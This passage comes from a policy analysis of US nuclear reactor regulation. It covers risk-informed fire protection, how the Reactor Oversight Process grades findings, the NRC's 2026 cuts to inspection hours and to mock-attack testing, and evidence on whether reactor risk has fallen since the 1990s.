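The new option relaxes the 1980 rule as written by letting plants keep cables together, rely on workers and skip some approvals. But it required more than many plants were actually doing, because it made them find their departures from the rule and either fix or justify them. Lochbaum, a critic of the program, wrote in 2014 that the switch was "not merely a paperwork exercise" and brought extensive modifications. He objected that the public had to wait for them, and called the promised gains safety IOUs. He counted more than 40 reactors that met neither set of rules.

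Under a 2004 policy, the NRC would not penalize certain fire violations while a licensee prepared to switch. The licensee had to confirm that none of them fell in the most serious category, plan to correct them, and keep compensatory measures in place. This encouraged plants to look for violations, since they need not fear a fine, but it also gave them a reason not to hurry. Seven years later, in December 2011, only four reactors had completed the switch. Jaczko, by then chairman and a supporter of the program, told licensees that he shared some of Gunter's frustration. The NRC later issued orders that made licensees' promises to apply binding.

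The fixed rule still put pressure on plants that were leaving it. The NRC could not compel anyone to choose a voluntary option, as Jaczko noted, but it could go back to enforcing the old rule. A plant in violation also had little protection from the backfit rule, which exempts changes needed for compliance. Owners had not faced this pressure in the igniter negotiations because they were not breaking any rule. Michael Carlson, a vice president at Cook, said the key reason his plant switched was the Commission's strong preference for the voluntary option. Risk models helped identify what to build at Harris and Oconee, but the owners had a reason to start because they had not met a deterministic requirement.

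About half the fleet never switched to the new option, so it would be an overstatement to call it the first effective enforcement of the 1980 rule. In 2011, 56 reactors were still under the old rule, and Gunter complained that they were staying there with the help of large numbers of exemptions. Southern Nuclear kept its Hatch and Vogtle plants under the old rule because complying seemed more predictable than using the new models. Gunter preferred barriers that had passed a fire test, and doubted that inspectors could win an argument about competing computer models. The new option probably made some of the least compliant plants safer than they had been, but it is unknown whether it made them as safe as full compliance with the 1980 rule would have.

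Settling that would take three estimates of each reactor's fire risk, all from the same up-to-date model: the risk before the switch, the risk now, and the risk if the owner had met every fixed requirement instead. The NRC would also need to publish how many departures each plant fixed with equipment, how many it covered with manual actions, and how many it justified by analysis alone. Fleet totals would hide the answer because plants took such different routes. *Implementing the NFPA 805 Process*, a technical reviewer's account, describes how plants differed in their modifications, their reliance on workers and their use of detailed modeling. The same estimates for the reactors that stayed under the old rule, with their exemptions included, would show whether fixed requirements protected those plants any better. Analysts could then use records of actual fires at both groups of plants to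 test the models' assumptions about how fires grow and how quickly people put them out.

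## Inspection and enforcement by risk significance

A requirement protects the public only if plants obey it, and the NRC checks this mainly by inspecting them. Since April 2000 it has inspected them under the Reactor Oversight Process, which grades many problems by how much they raised the estimated risk of core damage. Over the next 25 years serious findings became much rarer, while planned inspection hours rose and then fell to slightly below their original level. In 2026 the Commission approved a plan to cut those hours by 38 percent. The cut removes no safety requirement, so it would not show up in a count of rules, and little of it is based on a calculation of risk.

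### How a finding gets its color

The process grew out of two opposite complaints. In a 1994 survey funded by several utilities, 41 percent of plant employees reported retribution for refusing NRC requests. In 1997, GAO faulted the NRC for tolerating declining performance at some plants. Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues recount in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026) that Senator Pete Domenici threatened in 1998 to cut the NRC's budget by a third unless it adopted a risk-informed approach. That October, Jackson said the staff were trying to determine how much inspection even the best plants needed.

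Every plant receives a "baseline" inspection program. Two resident inspectors work at each site, and specialists visit from regional offices. When inspectors find that a licensee has not met a requirement or standard, they decide whether the problem is more than minor. If it is, they record a finding and give it a color. For reactor equipment, the color usually depends on how much the problem raised core damage frequency, averaged over a year.

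| Color | Increase in core damage frequency | NRC description of its significance | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in a million | Very low | Baseline inspection continues |
| White | 1 to 10 in a million | Low to moderate | Supplemental inspection |
| Yellow | 10 to 100 in a million | Substantial | Broader supplemental inspection |
| Red | More than 100 in a million | High | Most extensive supplemental inspection |

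The licensee must correct the problem whatever its color. The limits for large early releases are ten times lower. Findings about radiation, emergency planning and security follow other scales. For example, according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission manual, the agency judges security findings against the "design basis threat", a fixed description of the attackers a plant must be able to repel.

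Licensees also report performance indicators, such as the number of emergency shutdowns, and these get colors too. The NRC enters both the inspection findings and the indicators in its Action Matrix, a table whose columns range from normal inspection to a ban on operating the plant.

### One finding, worked through

Suppose inspectors at the example plant learn that a mechanic left a fuel valve closed for 21 days, during which one of the two emergency generators could not have started. As in the earlier repair-time example, having one generator out raised the frequency of the blackout accident by 153 in a million a year. Over 21 days that comes to 153 × 21/365, or 8.8 in a million, so the finding is White. It would have been Green if the valve had been closed for two days and Yellow if it had been closed for 24.

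The NRC later used this same averaging over time to defend the delay at Davis-Besse. The averaging makes more sense here because the agency is grading a lapse that has already ended.

Besides the duration, the licensee and the NRC can dispute whether the mistake could have affected the other generator. The calculation assumes that it could not. In the original example, both generators fail in 0.003 of cases and each fails in 0.02, so when one fails the other also fails 15 percent of the time. If the analysts decide that the same mechanic might have made the same mistake twice, they should use 15 percent as the other generator's chance of failure. The frequency while the valve was closed then becomes 0.03 × 0.15 × 0.3, or 1,350 in a million a year, and the finding rises to 76 in a million, well into Yellow. If the licensee persuades the NRC that the mistake was confined to one generator, the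 finding returns to White.

The finding's color also depends on the plant's other equipment. If the plant had a portable generator that worked nine times in ten, the 8.8 would fall to 0.88 and the finding would be Green, even though the mechanic's error would be the same. That is reasonable as a measure of danger, but it means plants could receive fewer serious findings without making fewer mistakes.

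### Why serious findings became rarer

The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) reviews the record. The table shows the main trends. Precursors are events or equipment problems that brought a plant measurably closer to core damage.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| White, Yellow and Red findings per year | About 70 percent lower since 2015 than in 2000–2014 |
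| White, Yellow and Red performance indicators per year | 86 percent lower in 2015–2024 than in 2000–2014 |
| Precursors per year | Down about 60 percent over 25 years |
| Emergency shutdowns per year | Since 2020, about half the 2000–2004 average |
| Green findings that came to light when something went wrong | Down 25 to 50 percent over 20 years |

Most findings have always been Green. Over ten years, inspectors made 972 findings under the procedure for checking how plants correct their own problems, and 12 of them were White. For 2025, 90 of 95 reactors were in the top performance category, according to RTO Insider's *NRC Finds Minor Violations, Elevates Oversight of 5 Reactors* (2026).

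Improvements at the plants explain much of the decline. Emergency shutdowns, which happen whether or not an inspector is watching, fell by half. The staff attributed much of the fall in serious findings to equipment that plants had added, which made a given failure less dangerous, as the portable generator does in the example. The trends are nearly the same per reactor, so plant closures made little difference.

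Fewer inspection hours explain less of the 70 percent fall in serious findings. The staff reported that baseline inspection fell 7 percent, from about 2,165 hours per site in 2000 to 2,012 before the latest changes. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* called this comparison somewhat misleading because hours had peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012. Even from that peak, hours fell only 16 percent, which could hardly account for the fall in serious findings by itself.

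Green findings that NRC inspectors identified fell much more steeply between 2015 and 2020 than those that came to light through a failure. They reached a low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections, and rose again afterwards. The low probably does not reflect a brief improvement in plant safety. The NRC also changed how inspectors judged what was minor, revised its examples of minor problems in 2019, and revised its backfit process in 2017. The staff therefore gave Green findings less weight than the other measures when they proposed cuts.

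The contribution of licensees' objections is harder to judge. Licensees can contest a serious color before it becomes final, and the generator example shows how one technical assumption could lower it. Comparing preliminary and final colors would show how often colors are lowered. The fall in emergency shutdowns suggests that objections are not the main explanation, but some findings may still have ended up a color too low.

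These measures cover only dangers that someone has found. In April 2002, a month after workers discovered the hole at Davis-Besse, the NRC's assessment of the previous year still placed the plant among the best in the country, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011).

### Different results in different regions

The NRC has also had trouble getting its regional offices to record findings consistently. The gap between regions in the number of Green findings peaked in 2013, the year GAO published a report on it. Two plants with the same faults could have had quite different records depending on which office inspected them.

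The agency responded with guidance and training in 2015, and differences between the regions narrowed. The training also contributed to the drop in Green findings, so part of that decline reflects a change in inspectors' habits. But the NRC gave the training only once, and its staff expected the effect to fade as inspectors left. The problem kept appearing in surveys and evaluations until 2023.

Regional audits continued, and one in 2024 produced four recommendations for Region III, according to NRC staff. In April 2025 the Commission suspended parts of the program's yearly self-assessment for 2024 and 2025, including the annual report, because the ADVANCE Act required similar work. The staff had acknowledged that nothing under that law would replace the regional audits.

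### Whether the process handcuffs the regulator

At the June 2000 briefing, Riccio told the commissioners that the process, then two months old, "handcuffs the regulator". He thought it specified when the NRC was allowed to regulate instead of regulating the industry. He believed an inspector who saw something important to safety should be able to act on it directly.

Merrifield had defended the process a few minutes earlier. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission transcript, he said the agency had found some areas it had not inspected enough, where it was now doing more, and others where the risk did not justify the time it had been spending. He considered this an improvement, and a risk-informed program ought to make such changes.

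Riccio's charge was too strong. The NRC can still order a dangerous plant to shut down, and it can escalate even a minor violation if the licensee leaves it uncorrected or commits it deliberately. But he was right that the process limits what inspectors can do when small problems accumulate. The Union of Concerned Scientists has pointed out that no number of Green findings moves a plant into closer oversight.

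In January 2026 the Commission extended this treatment to some White findings. Several Whites together no longer move a plant from the second column of the Action Matrix to the third. Whites that the licensee itself finds no longer count in the matrix at all, although the NRC still inspects the correction. A good argument for the second change is that a company that expects punishment for reporting a fault has less reason to look for one. The first change is harder to defend on grounds of risk, because four separate faults that each added 9 in a million would together add 36 in a million, which would be Yellow if it came from a single fault.

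### Where the 38 percent comes from

The ADVANCE Act required the NRC to identify improvements to its inspections, and Executive Order 14300 directed it to reduce unnecessary burdens. The agency's first change, in July 2025, was to have inspectors check the minimum number of items in each procedure instead of an average number. In February 2026 the staff proposed much larger changes. The table gives planned hours per site per year, including the effect of the 2025 change.

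| Area | Before | Staff plan | Main reasons the staff gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | Overlapping procedures, few findings, better industry performance |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | No significant problems in past inspections |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | Low value of some inspections, more remote work |
| Security | 287 | 149 | Less checking of separate rules, more observation of performance |
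| Problem correction, indicators and events | 327 | 165 | No White findings from team inspections |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | |

In 2000, Merrifield described the program as doing more in some places and less in others. That description no longer fits the totals, because every area lost hours, but it still fits some individual procedures. For instance, the staff added time for testing and maintaining equipment important to risk, partly to cover work from procedures they wanted to drop.

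Risk estimates support the overall cut indirectly, since the number of precursors, which is a measure of risk, fell. But the staff acknowledged that they could not calculate exactly how many hours of inspection a given level of performance required. For most individual cuts they relied on past findings, overlap and the opinions of inspectors and licensees, not on an estimated change in core damage frequency.

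Where the staff did cite plants' risk models, the results supported limiting the cuts to inspection. The models showed that fires contribute significantly to core damage frequency, so the staff kept a comprehensive fire inspection and lowered the range of required checks only from 16–24 to 12–20. By contrast, they cited survey data and industry performance when they proposed fewer hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, the damage that inspectors had missed at Davis-Besse.

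A low number of findings is an ambiguous reason to inspect less. The inspection may be a waste of time, as the NRC argued in *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), or plants may behave well because they expect to be inspected. Riccio made a similar point in 2000, when he said that 20 years without a meltdown did not justify removing the rules that had helped to prevent one.

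Marzano (2026) gave another reason for caution in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*. Engineering inspectors look for equipment that is close to failing, so most of what they find is Green. A pump with a hidden design flaw may cause no trouble until the accident it was built to handle. The staff conceded that without large team inspections "some latent issues may be missed", and that the NRC might be slower to notice early signs of decline.

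The commissioners restored one inspection and cut another further. The staff had wanted to end the team inspection of how plants find and correct their own problems. Crowell objected that judging this inspection by its lack of White findings misrepresented its purpose, which was to check that the system for catching problems worked. The Commission kept the inspection but held it every three years instead of every two, with two fewer inspectors and a narrower scope.

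The staff had proposed a 175-hour engineering inspection every year, down from an average of 280 hours. Both Crowell and Marzano wanted it to stay annual. The Commission's March 2026 decision made it once every three years, or about 58 hours a year, nearly 80 percent below the 280-hour average. The decision gives no risk estimate for this change, but it refers to the agency's resources shifting "from oversight to licensing". Crowell had warned about that shift, noting that investigators of the Three Mile Island accident had blamed the NRC for being too preoccupied with licensing new plants.

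The plan also relies more on resident inspectors, who will take over some work from regional specialists. In 2025, seven resident offices fell below 90 percent of their planned staffing, though this was better than in earlier years, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### Recording fewer small problems

The same March decision raised the threshold for recording any finding. Under the new criteria, a problem with safety equipment is more than minor only if it has an actual effect, such as leaving the equipment unable to do its job. A fault is minor if it reduces the margin but the equipment would still work, or if it might cause an emergency shutdown but has not yet done so.

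The argument for the change is that it would make inspectors' judgments more consistent. Inspectors had disagreed for years about what counted as minor, and a test based on actual effects should leave less room for opinion. Licensees must still correct minor problems. Crowell and Marzano both supported the new threshold, although Marzano wanted public inspection reports to include how licensees handled the violations inspectors found.

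The NRC risks missing problems while they are still small. Crowell cited a dissenting staff view that the new threshold and the loss of the team inspection could together let performance decline unnoticed until something more serious happened. Marzano feared that the changes might turn "a proactive process into a reactive one". Keeping a smaller team inspection partly addresses this objection.

The change will also almost certainly reduce the number of recorded Green findings, and that drop will not be evidence that plants have improved. The staff used findings per inspection hour to help decide which procedures to cut. If they use that measure again without adjusting for the new threshold, more inspections will look unproductive only because inspectors are recording less.

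The Commission ordered reviews of the changes, including an assessment of how they combine with the wider rewrite of the rules, and told the staff to adjust the program if safety declined. Crowell had asked the staff to specify by the end of 2026 what evidence would indicate harm. Specifying this would be valuable because the old trend in Green findings can no longer provide such evidence.

### The end of NRC-led mock attacks

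The change least connected to a risk estimate concerns security. Every three years, the NRC has staged a mock attack at each plant to test its guards. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, recounts that an earlier version of these tests had covered 57 plants by 1998, and that guards at 27 of them had failed to stop the mock attackers from simulating enough damage to cause a meltdown. The industry proposed running its own exercises with the NRC observing, but the September 2001 attacks ended that proposal. In 2005, Congress made testing every three years a legal requirement.

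In the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the staff proposed two NRC-run exercises per visit, because a single one might end quickly or test only one line of attack. The commissioners chose one, and decided that after the current three-year cycle, which began in January 2026, the agency would only observe an exercise run by the licensee. The transition plan is due by June 2028. Meanwhile, licensees get a larger role in writing the scenarios, and industry representatives are developing, subject to NRC review, the scoring method that will limit how complex an attack can be.

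The NRC argues in its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) that its new security program looks at a plant's overall performance instead of a list of separate requirements, at about half the previous cost. Guards have improved. Lyman puts the recent failure rate at 5 to 10 percent of plants tested each year, compared with 47 percent in the earlier program. But the NRC ran those tests, so the improvement does not show how well exercises run by the plants themselves would detect a weak guard force. The agency also did not base the decision on an estimate of how likely an attack is.

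The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) compares the future exercises to professional wrestling and says they violate the 2005 law. The law requires the Commission to conduct security evaluations that include mock attacks, which leaves some room to argue that a licensee could run the attack while the NRC evaluates it. The law also requires the Commission to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the result. A company that supplies the guards, helps write the scenario and runs the exercise has an obvious conflict. The Commission's April 2026 decision leaves the details of the new arrangement to the transition plan.

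## Whether reactor risk has risen or fallen

American reactors are very probably safer than they were in the early 1990s. They have fewer emergency shutdowns, their equipment fails less often, and they have more ways to keep the fuel cool when something breaks. It is much harder to establish how much safer they are, or how much of the change came from risk-informed regulation.

### The factor of 20

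At the NRC's annual conference in March 2024, Doug True of NEI showed a chart headed "Risk-informing Improves Safety". *The Evolving Role of Risk-informed Decisionmaking in Nuclear Safety* (True 2024) reports that the industry's average core damage frequency had fallen by a factor of 20 since 1992. True credited repairs to weak points found in plants' own risk studies, other plant modifications, more efficient operation, the maintenance rule, and the portable pumps and generators that plants bought after Fukushima. The NRC required the portable equipment in response to that disaster, so it is questionable to count it as a benefit of risk-informing.

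The claimed improvement has grown. A 2001 EPRI paper that True co-wrote put the drop at nearly threefold between 1992 and 2000. Markley (2001), in *Nuclear Energy Institute Letter Concerning the Electric Power Research Institute Paper*, passed it to the NRC's outside advisers with the reserved comment that it "appears to promote the notion" of a direct link between risk information and better performance. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (Nuclear Energy Institute, 2020) put the drop at a factor of 10.

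The 2001 and 2024 charts cover only "internal events", such as burst pipes, failed pumps and lost power, and leave out fires and earthquakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant's risk from internal events falls from 100 to 5 in a million a year while its risk from fires and earthquakes stays at 40. The total falls from 140 to 45, a factor of about three. Mark Thaggard, who directed the NRC's risk analysis division, noted in *Perspective on Safety Improvements for Commercial Nuclear Power Plants* that the large reduction in the agency's own figures was limited to internal events and that external hazards could add significantly to a plant's risk.

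The 2024 chart also combines data from different sources, including the plants' first risk studies from the early 1990s and figures that licensees later reported under the NRC's oversight program. A falling line could therefore mean that plants improved, that analysts had better data, or that analysts replaced a pessimistic model with a more realistic one.

### What remains when the models stay the same

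In its 2020 publication, NEI tried to separate these causes. It ran the NRC's risk models for six common types of plant with current data and then with NRC data from before the risk-informed programs. Only the data changed, so the results exclude the effects of new equipment and new modeling methods.

| Data updated | Average reduction in core damage frequency | Range across the six plants |
|---|---|---|
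| How often accidents start | 3.0 times | 1.8 to 4.9 |
| How often equipment fails | 2.1 times | 1.3 to 3.4 |
| Equipment failures and time out of service together | 1.9 times | 1.3 to 2.6 |
| All of the above | 4.3 times | 2.7 to 6.8 |

The rows do not multiply exactly to the overall reduction, because each is an average and some chains of failures depend on only some of the inputs. The overall reduction, by a factor of 4.3, is the most credible number in the debate because it is based on recorded events and on models that the industry did not write.

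The drop from 20 to 4.3 is a factor of nearly 5. Some of that decline must be real, because plants have added equipment and improved their procedures since 1992. But the Nuclear Energy Institute acknowledged that better models had also given "a clearer picture of actual risk", and it did not estimate how much of the decline was due to the models.

Recalculating the risk at a single plant can noticeably change the average. Lochbaum reported that a recalculation at Watts Bar cut the estimated core damage frequency from 330 to 80 in a million per year, enough to lower the average of 100 reactors by 2.5 in a million. Lochbaum thought the owner had adjusted the numbers until they looked acceptable. The revision may have been justified, but in that case the plant had never been as dangerous as the 1992 baseline implied.

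The fixed-model study also gives a rare indication of how much risk the relief programs added. Equipment now spends slightly more time out of service, which NEI attributed mainly to longer permitted repair times and to maintenance while the reactor is running. The extra downtime reduced the gain from better equipment from a factor of 2.1 to 1.9, which means it raised core damage frequency by roughly a tenth. The six plants now average about 11 in a million a year, so the increase is about 1 in a million, which is small compared with the improvements. NEI would add that the extra maintenance is one reason the equipment fails less. But the study came out before many plants had flexible repair times, so it does not measure what that program has added since.

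### The case against the models in 2000

A risk model can be wrong even if it stays the same. Lochbaum's August 2000 critique is still the most detailed argument that PRA results were too unreliable to justify relaxing requirements.

He first compared plants that should have had similar results. At Callaway, the most likely cause of core damage was a burst pipe flooding Room 3101, which contained electrical equipment. Its twin, Wolf Creek, had an equivalent room, but its owner calculated that a flood there was ten times less likely to damage the fuel. The calculated risks for the neighboring Indian Point 2 and 3 reactors differed by only 27 percent overall, but by 89 percent for one type of accident. Owners also defined core damage differently, some by the water level in the reactor and others by the temperature or oxidation of the fuel's cladding.

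Lochbaum also checked one prediction against experience. Reactors designed by General Electric have a backup system that injects a neutron-absorbing liquid if the control rods fail to stop the reaction. The owner of the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania calculated that the system would fail once in 16,666 attempts. If the system were that reliable at all 35 such reactors, routine tests would reveal one failure every 40 to 119 years. Lochbaum quickly found three reports of failed systems between December 1996 and August 1998, one of them from Susquehanna.

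A licensee may have to report equipment as inoperable even if it would have worked in an emergency, so such reports can overstate the risk. But at the Big Rock Point plant in Michigan, the system had been completely disabled for at least 13 years. Even if the other reactors' systems had worked perfectly for 25 years, that one fault would have made the system unavailable about 1 time in 70 across the group. A model that counts only random failures of pumps and valves will miss a fault of this kind.

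Design errors are a particularly problematic omission from the models. The NRC recorded 3,540 of them between 1985 and 1994, almost one a day. Thadani told Jackson in January 1999 that the models did not cover them and called this "a recognized weakness". He reasoned that a design error is a blunder that a plant either has or does not have, so it does not fit a calculation about random events. That may be a good reason not to assign each valve a probability of bad design, but it does not justify treating the probability as zero across a fleet with thousands of known errors.

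Most models also assumed that equipment failed at a constant rate, although old parts wear out. In 1986, for example, an eroded pipe burst at a plant in Virginia and killed four workers. The models also assumed that the reactor vessel never fails and that plants comply with every regulation. NEI confirmed the last assumption in 2020, describing the calculated frequency as the risk that remains once a plant meets the rules. Licensees were reporting more than a thousand violations a year when Lochbaum wrote. Most were surely minor, but assuming compliance lowers the risk estimate whenever a violation involves equipment that matters to safety.

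His most striking evidence came from researchers at the Idaho National Engineering and Environmental Laboratory, who examined 20 recent events at nuclear plants. Human performance accounted for 5 to 8 percent of risk in the plants' risk models, but in the 20 events it accounted on average for more than 90 percent of the event's importance. The researchers found that the models dealt poorly with mistakes that go unnoticed until something else goes wrong, and with several failures at once.

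These percentages measure different things. One is a share of all the accidents included in a model, and the other comes from events in which something had already gone wrong, where mistakes are bound to be common. The models also count some human errors as equipment failures. If a mechanic assembles a pump badly and it fails a test, the failure is included in the pump's failure rate. The same is true of many aging parts and design errors. The models miss faults that stay hidden during tests and appear only in an accident, which are the faults a plant most needs a safety margin for.

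Lochbaum concluded that these omissions made the estimates too low. Each omission, taken separately, probably did lower them. But other assumptions can raise an estimate, as licensees later complained the fire models did, so a plant's total was not necessarily too low. Because of the omissions, nobody knew how large the error was.

### What standards and peer reviews fixed

In one early comparison, the NRC's estimate of the risk from the Browns Ferry fire was about 100 times the industry's. Lochbaum later accepted that new models and scarce data could readily explain such gaps, and wrote that both the models and the data had since improved greatly.

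When the NRC published its 1998 guide, it acknowledged that it had neither written nor endorsed a PRA standard. Engineering societies have since produced standards, and the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.200 explains when a model is acceptable. NRC's *ACRS 2020 Letter Reports* includes a letter on the guide's third revision. The standards and guidance address the problem of the twin plants. A common definition of core damage makes results more comparable, and a reviewer from another plant can ask why a flood in one twin's Room 3101 is ten times less dangerous than a flood in the other's.

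Peer reviewers check a model against accepted methods, however, so they are unlikely to correct an omission that those methods permit. In 2001, even the best reviewers would probably have passed a model of Davis-Besse that ignored boric acid corrosion of the vessel head, because experts did not expect it. A standard also cannot supply data on combinations of failures that have never occurred.

Problems with model quality continued after the standards appeared. According to the NRC, the adequacy of the models and their uncertainties were among the main concerns when it formed its committee of senior managers on risk-informed decisions in 2014, partly because defects had emerged in the fire protection reviews. The agency suspended the committee's internal meetings in 2019 because other programs had taken over its work.

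The later models are therefore better evidence than those Lochbaum attacked, especially for comparing one pump with another in the same plant. They are weaker evidence for a plant's total risk, because an unknown omission affects the total even when the parts are ranked correctly.

### Why the absence of meltdowns proves little

No US power reactor has had a meltdown since Three Mile Island in 1979, but serious accidents are so rare that a long period without one is compatible with very different levels of risk.

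A reactor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage each year has a 0.9999 chance of avoiding it that year. Over 2,500 reactor-years, the chance of no core damage is 0.9999 raised to the power of 2,500, or about 78 percent. At an annual risk of 1 in 1,000, ten times the NRC's benchmark, the chance of no core damage is still 8 percent.

The actual record since the NRC adopted its 1995 policy is somewhat longer, at roughly 3,100 reactor-years. This estimate assumes an average of about 100 reactors over 31 years. The plants' first risk studies covered 106 reactors, and 94 were operating in July 2025, according to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*.

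| True core damage frequency | Chance of no accident in 2,500 reactor-years | Chance of no accident in 3,100 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 98% | 97% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 78% | 73% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 61% | 54% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 29% | 21% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 4.5% |

The record is good evidence against an accident frequency of 1 in 1,000 or higher, but it hardly distinguishes 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 10,000. It could not show the effect of the relief programs at all. If those programs had doubled the true frequency from 20 to 40 in a million, the chance of an accident-free record would have fallen only from 94 to 88 percent.

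Critics have tried to get a firmer answer from accidents worldwide. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima destroyed the cores of five reactors in roughly 14,500 reactor-years of operation up to 2011. That is about one core per 2,900 reactor-years, or one accident per 4,800 if Fukushima's three reactors count as one. Both rates are well above most PRA estimates. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) recounts that Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, started a project in 2013 to answer this criticism because he was concerned that it rested on an oversimplified analysis.

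He had a point, since no US power plant uses the Chernobyl design and inland plants are not exposed to tsunamis. But almost every accident has a specific cause that engineers later fix, and excluding every such accident would produce a rate near zero. The worldwide accident record is too crude to give the risk at a particular American plant, but it is a reason to doubt estimates far below 1 in 10,000 that come from models alone.

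### Near misses

Accident precursors are much more common than accidents, so they can reveal a change in risk sooner. The NRC counts an event or fault as a precursor if it brought at least a 1 in a million chance of core damage, although the threshold is higher for some events. It calls a precursor significant if the chance was at least 1 in 1,000. The calculation still uses a risk model, but it starts from an event or fault that actually occurred. The NRC describes its precursor program as a partial check on the accidents that probabilistic risk assessments predict.

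In 2024, plants sent the NRC 165 event reports. Analysts set aside 141, studied the other 24, and found nine precursors. A tenth came from an inspection finding for which the plant had not filed a report. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 74 precursors for 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the program began. Because analysts identify most precursors from plants' own reports, the 2026 inspection cuts should affect this count less than they affect the number of inspection findings.

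The number of precursors showed no significant trend within the decade, and Hunter found no indication that the "cumulative impact" of risk-informed initiatives was raising risk. These findings are the NRC's most direct answer to the watchdogs. They are evidence against a large increase in risk, but a weak test for a moderate one. At a constant rate, each half of the decade would have had about 37 precursors, and chance alone could easily have produced 32 in one half and 42 in the other. A real increase of nearly a third could therefore look like random variation.

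Precursor counts are even less sensitive to the parts that lost special treatment, because the failure of one should at most double core damage frequency. At a plant with a frequency of 11 in a million, such a failure lasting a month would add at most 0.9 in a million to the chance of core damage, just below the threshold for a precursor. Hundreds of these parts could become less reliable without any failure counting as a precursor, unless several failed together.

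Two losses of outside power account for about 65 percent of the total risk from all 74 precursors, so the number of precursors can fall while the total risk rises, or the reverse. The NRC also tracks the total risk each year, and it showed no significant trend either.

The least reassuring figure is for emergency diesel generators, whose failures produced 16 precursors in the three years to 2024, tying the record set in 1990–1992. At Catawba in South Carolina, a failed controller for a generator room's ventilation led to a fault that lasted 274 days, and at FitzPatrick in New York, a leaking gasket led to one that lasted 195 days.

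This increase is not statistically significant over the full decade, and the count includes some double entries. For example, one failed generator at Susquehanna counted as two precursors because it served both reactors. Hunter's figures do not link the failures to relaxed testing or repair times. Less testing could lead to generator failures, however, and the NRC could check for this by comparing test schedules at the plants where generators failed with those at other plants.

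### Emergency shutdowns and the timing of the gains

Emergency shutdowns can be counted without a risk model. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute, there were 285 unplanned shutdowns in 1988, 157 in 1995, 80 in 1998 and 48 in 2019. The 1998 figure was unusually low, and there were 100 the next year, but most of the decline clearly happened before the NRC began granting relief under its 1998 guide.

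Other measures have a similar history. The EPRI paper reported that significant events per reactor fell tenfold between 1992 and 2000. The fleet's annual average has been close to zero for more than 25 years, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance*, which leaves little room for further improvement. Thaggard reviewed 51 measures of safety and found eight clearly improving, one worsening and 32 with no clear trend. Most of the others appeared favorable. He concluded that safety had kept improving gradually since 2000, but by less than in the previous decade.

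Plants began studying their own risks after the NRC's 1988 request, and many fixed what they found, so some of the improvements of the 1990s can reasonably be credited to PRA. The relief programs can't have contributed much to those improvements, because most of them came later. But progress continued after 2000, though more slowly, which weakens the watchdogs' case.

The measure that worsened was the time it takes to restore outside power after a plant loses it. In the generator example, longer outages would raise the chance that workers fail to restore power before the fuel is damaged. But plants now lose outside power less often, which lowers the risk.

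A fall in shutdowns is also incomplete evidence of safety. Each shutdown depends on the plant's safety systems working, so fewer shutdowns mean fewer chances for an accident to begin, but they do not show that a pump left idle for years would start.

### What happened when plants were sold

Riccio argued in 2000 that competition would push companies to economize on safety. The economist Catherine Hausman tested a version of this claim. About half of US power reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent companies that sold electricity in competitive markets. If competition made owners careless, safety should have worsened at those reactors compared with the rest.

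Hausman uses difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. Suppose, with invented figures, that emergency shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.5 a year at the plants that were sold and from 1.0 to 0.7 at the others. Hausman would subtract the second group's fall of 0.3, assuming it came from causes common to both groups, and attribute the remaining 0.2 to the sales. This improves on NEI's charts, which have no comparison group.

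Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that after the plants were sold, several measures of safety improved and the plants generated more electricity. Her explanation was that a safety problem can force a costly shutdown, so an owner that depends on selling electricity on the market has a strong reason to prevent such problems. Her summary for the London School of Economics (Hausman 2014) concluded more cautiously that safety had not worsened and might have improved.

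In a replication, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Zhen Lei and Chen-Hao Tsai corrected what they considered problems in the data and methods and estimated a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was not statistically significant when they used only data from before 2008, or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded in *Comment* to the issues they raised.

The two sides disagree about whether safety improved, so neither side's results support Riccio's prediction of harm, at least for events frequent enough to count. But owners lose money from an emergency shutdown whether or not it endangers anyone. They have less reason to maintain a pump needed only in a rare accident, because neglecting it will probably never lose them money. Hausman's explanation therefore works best for the failures she had the data to measure.

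The study also does not isolate the effect of risk-informed regulation. Both groups of plants had access to the same relief programs, and the method removes any effect the groups shared.

### What risk would have been without the relief

A fair test would compare today's plants with the same plants under the old requirements. Licensees that switched to the risk-informed fire protection rule made something close to this comparison, because they had to estimate how each plant's risk differed from what it would be if the plant met the fixed rule. About half reported a net reduction, and the combined risk of all the plants fell by roughly 50 percent, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute. This is better evidence for the fire program than a count of modifications. But the licensees produced the estimates with the disputed fire models, and additions such as new pumps may have offset weaker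 fire barriers. The fire program also combined relief with construction work, which most of the other programs do not require.

In August 1998 the NRC approved relaxed testing at the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, an early adopter of those programs. Five months later Gary Holahan, an NRC manager, told the commissioners that the examples so far had improved safety as well as reducing burdens, according to NRC's *Briefing on Risk-Informed Initiatives* (1999). He reasoned that the few components that gained attention mattered more than the many that lost it. That was plausible, but too little time had passed to test it.

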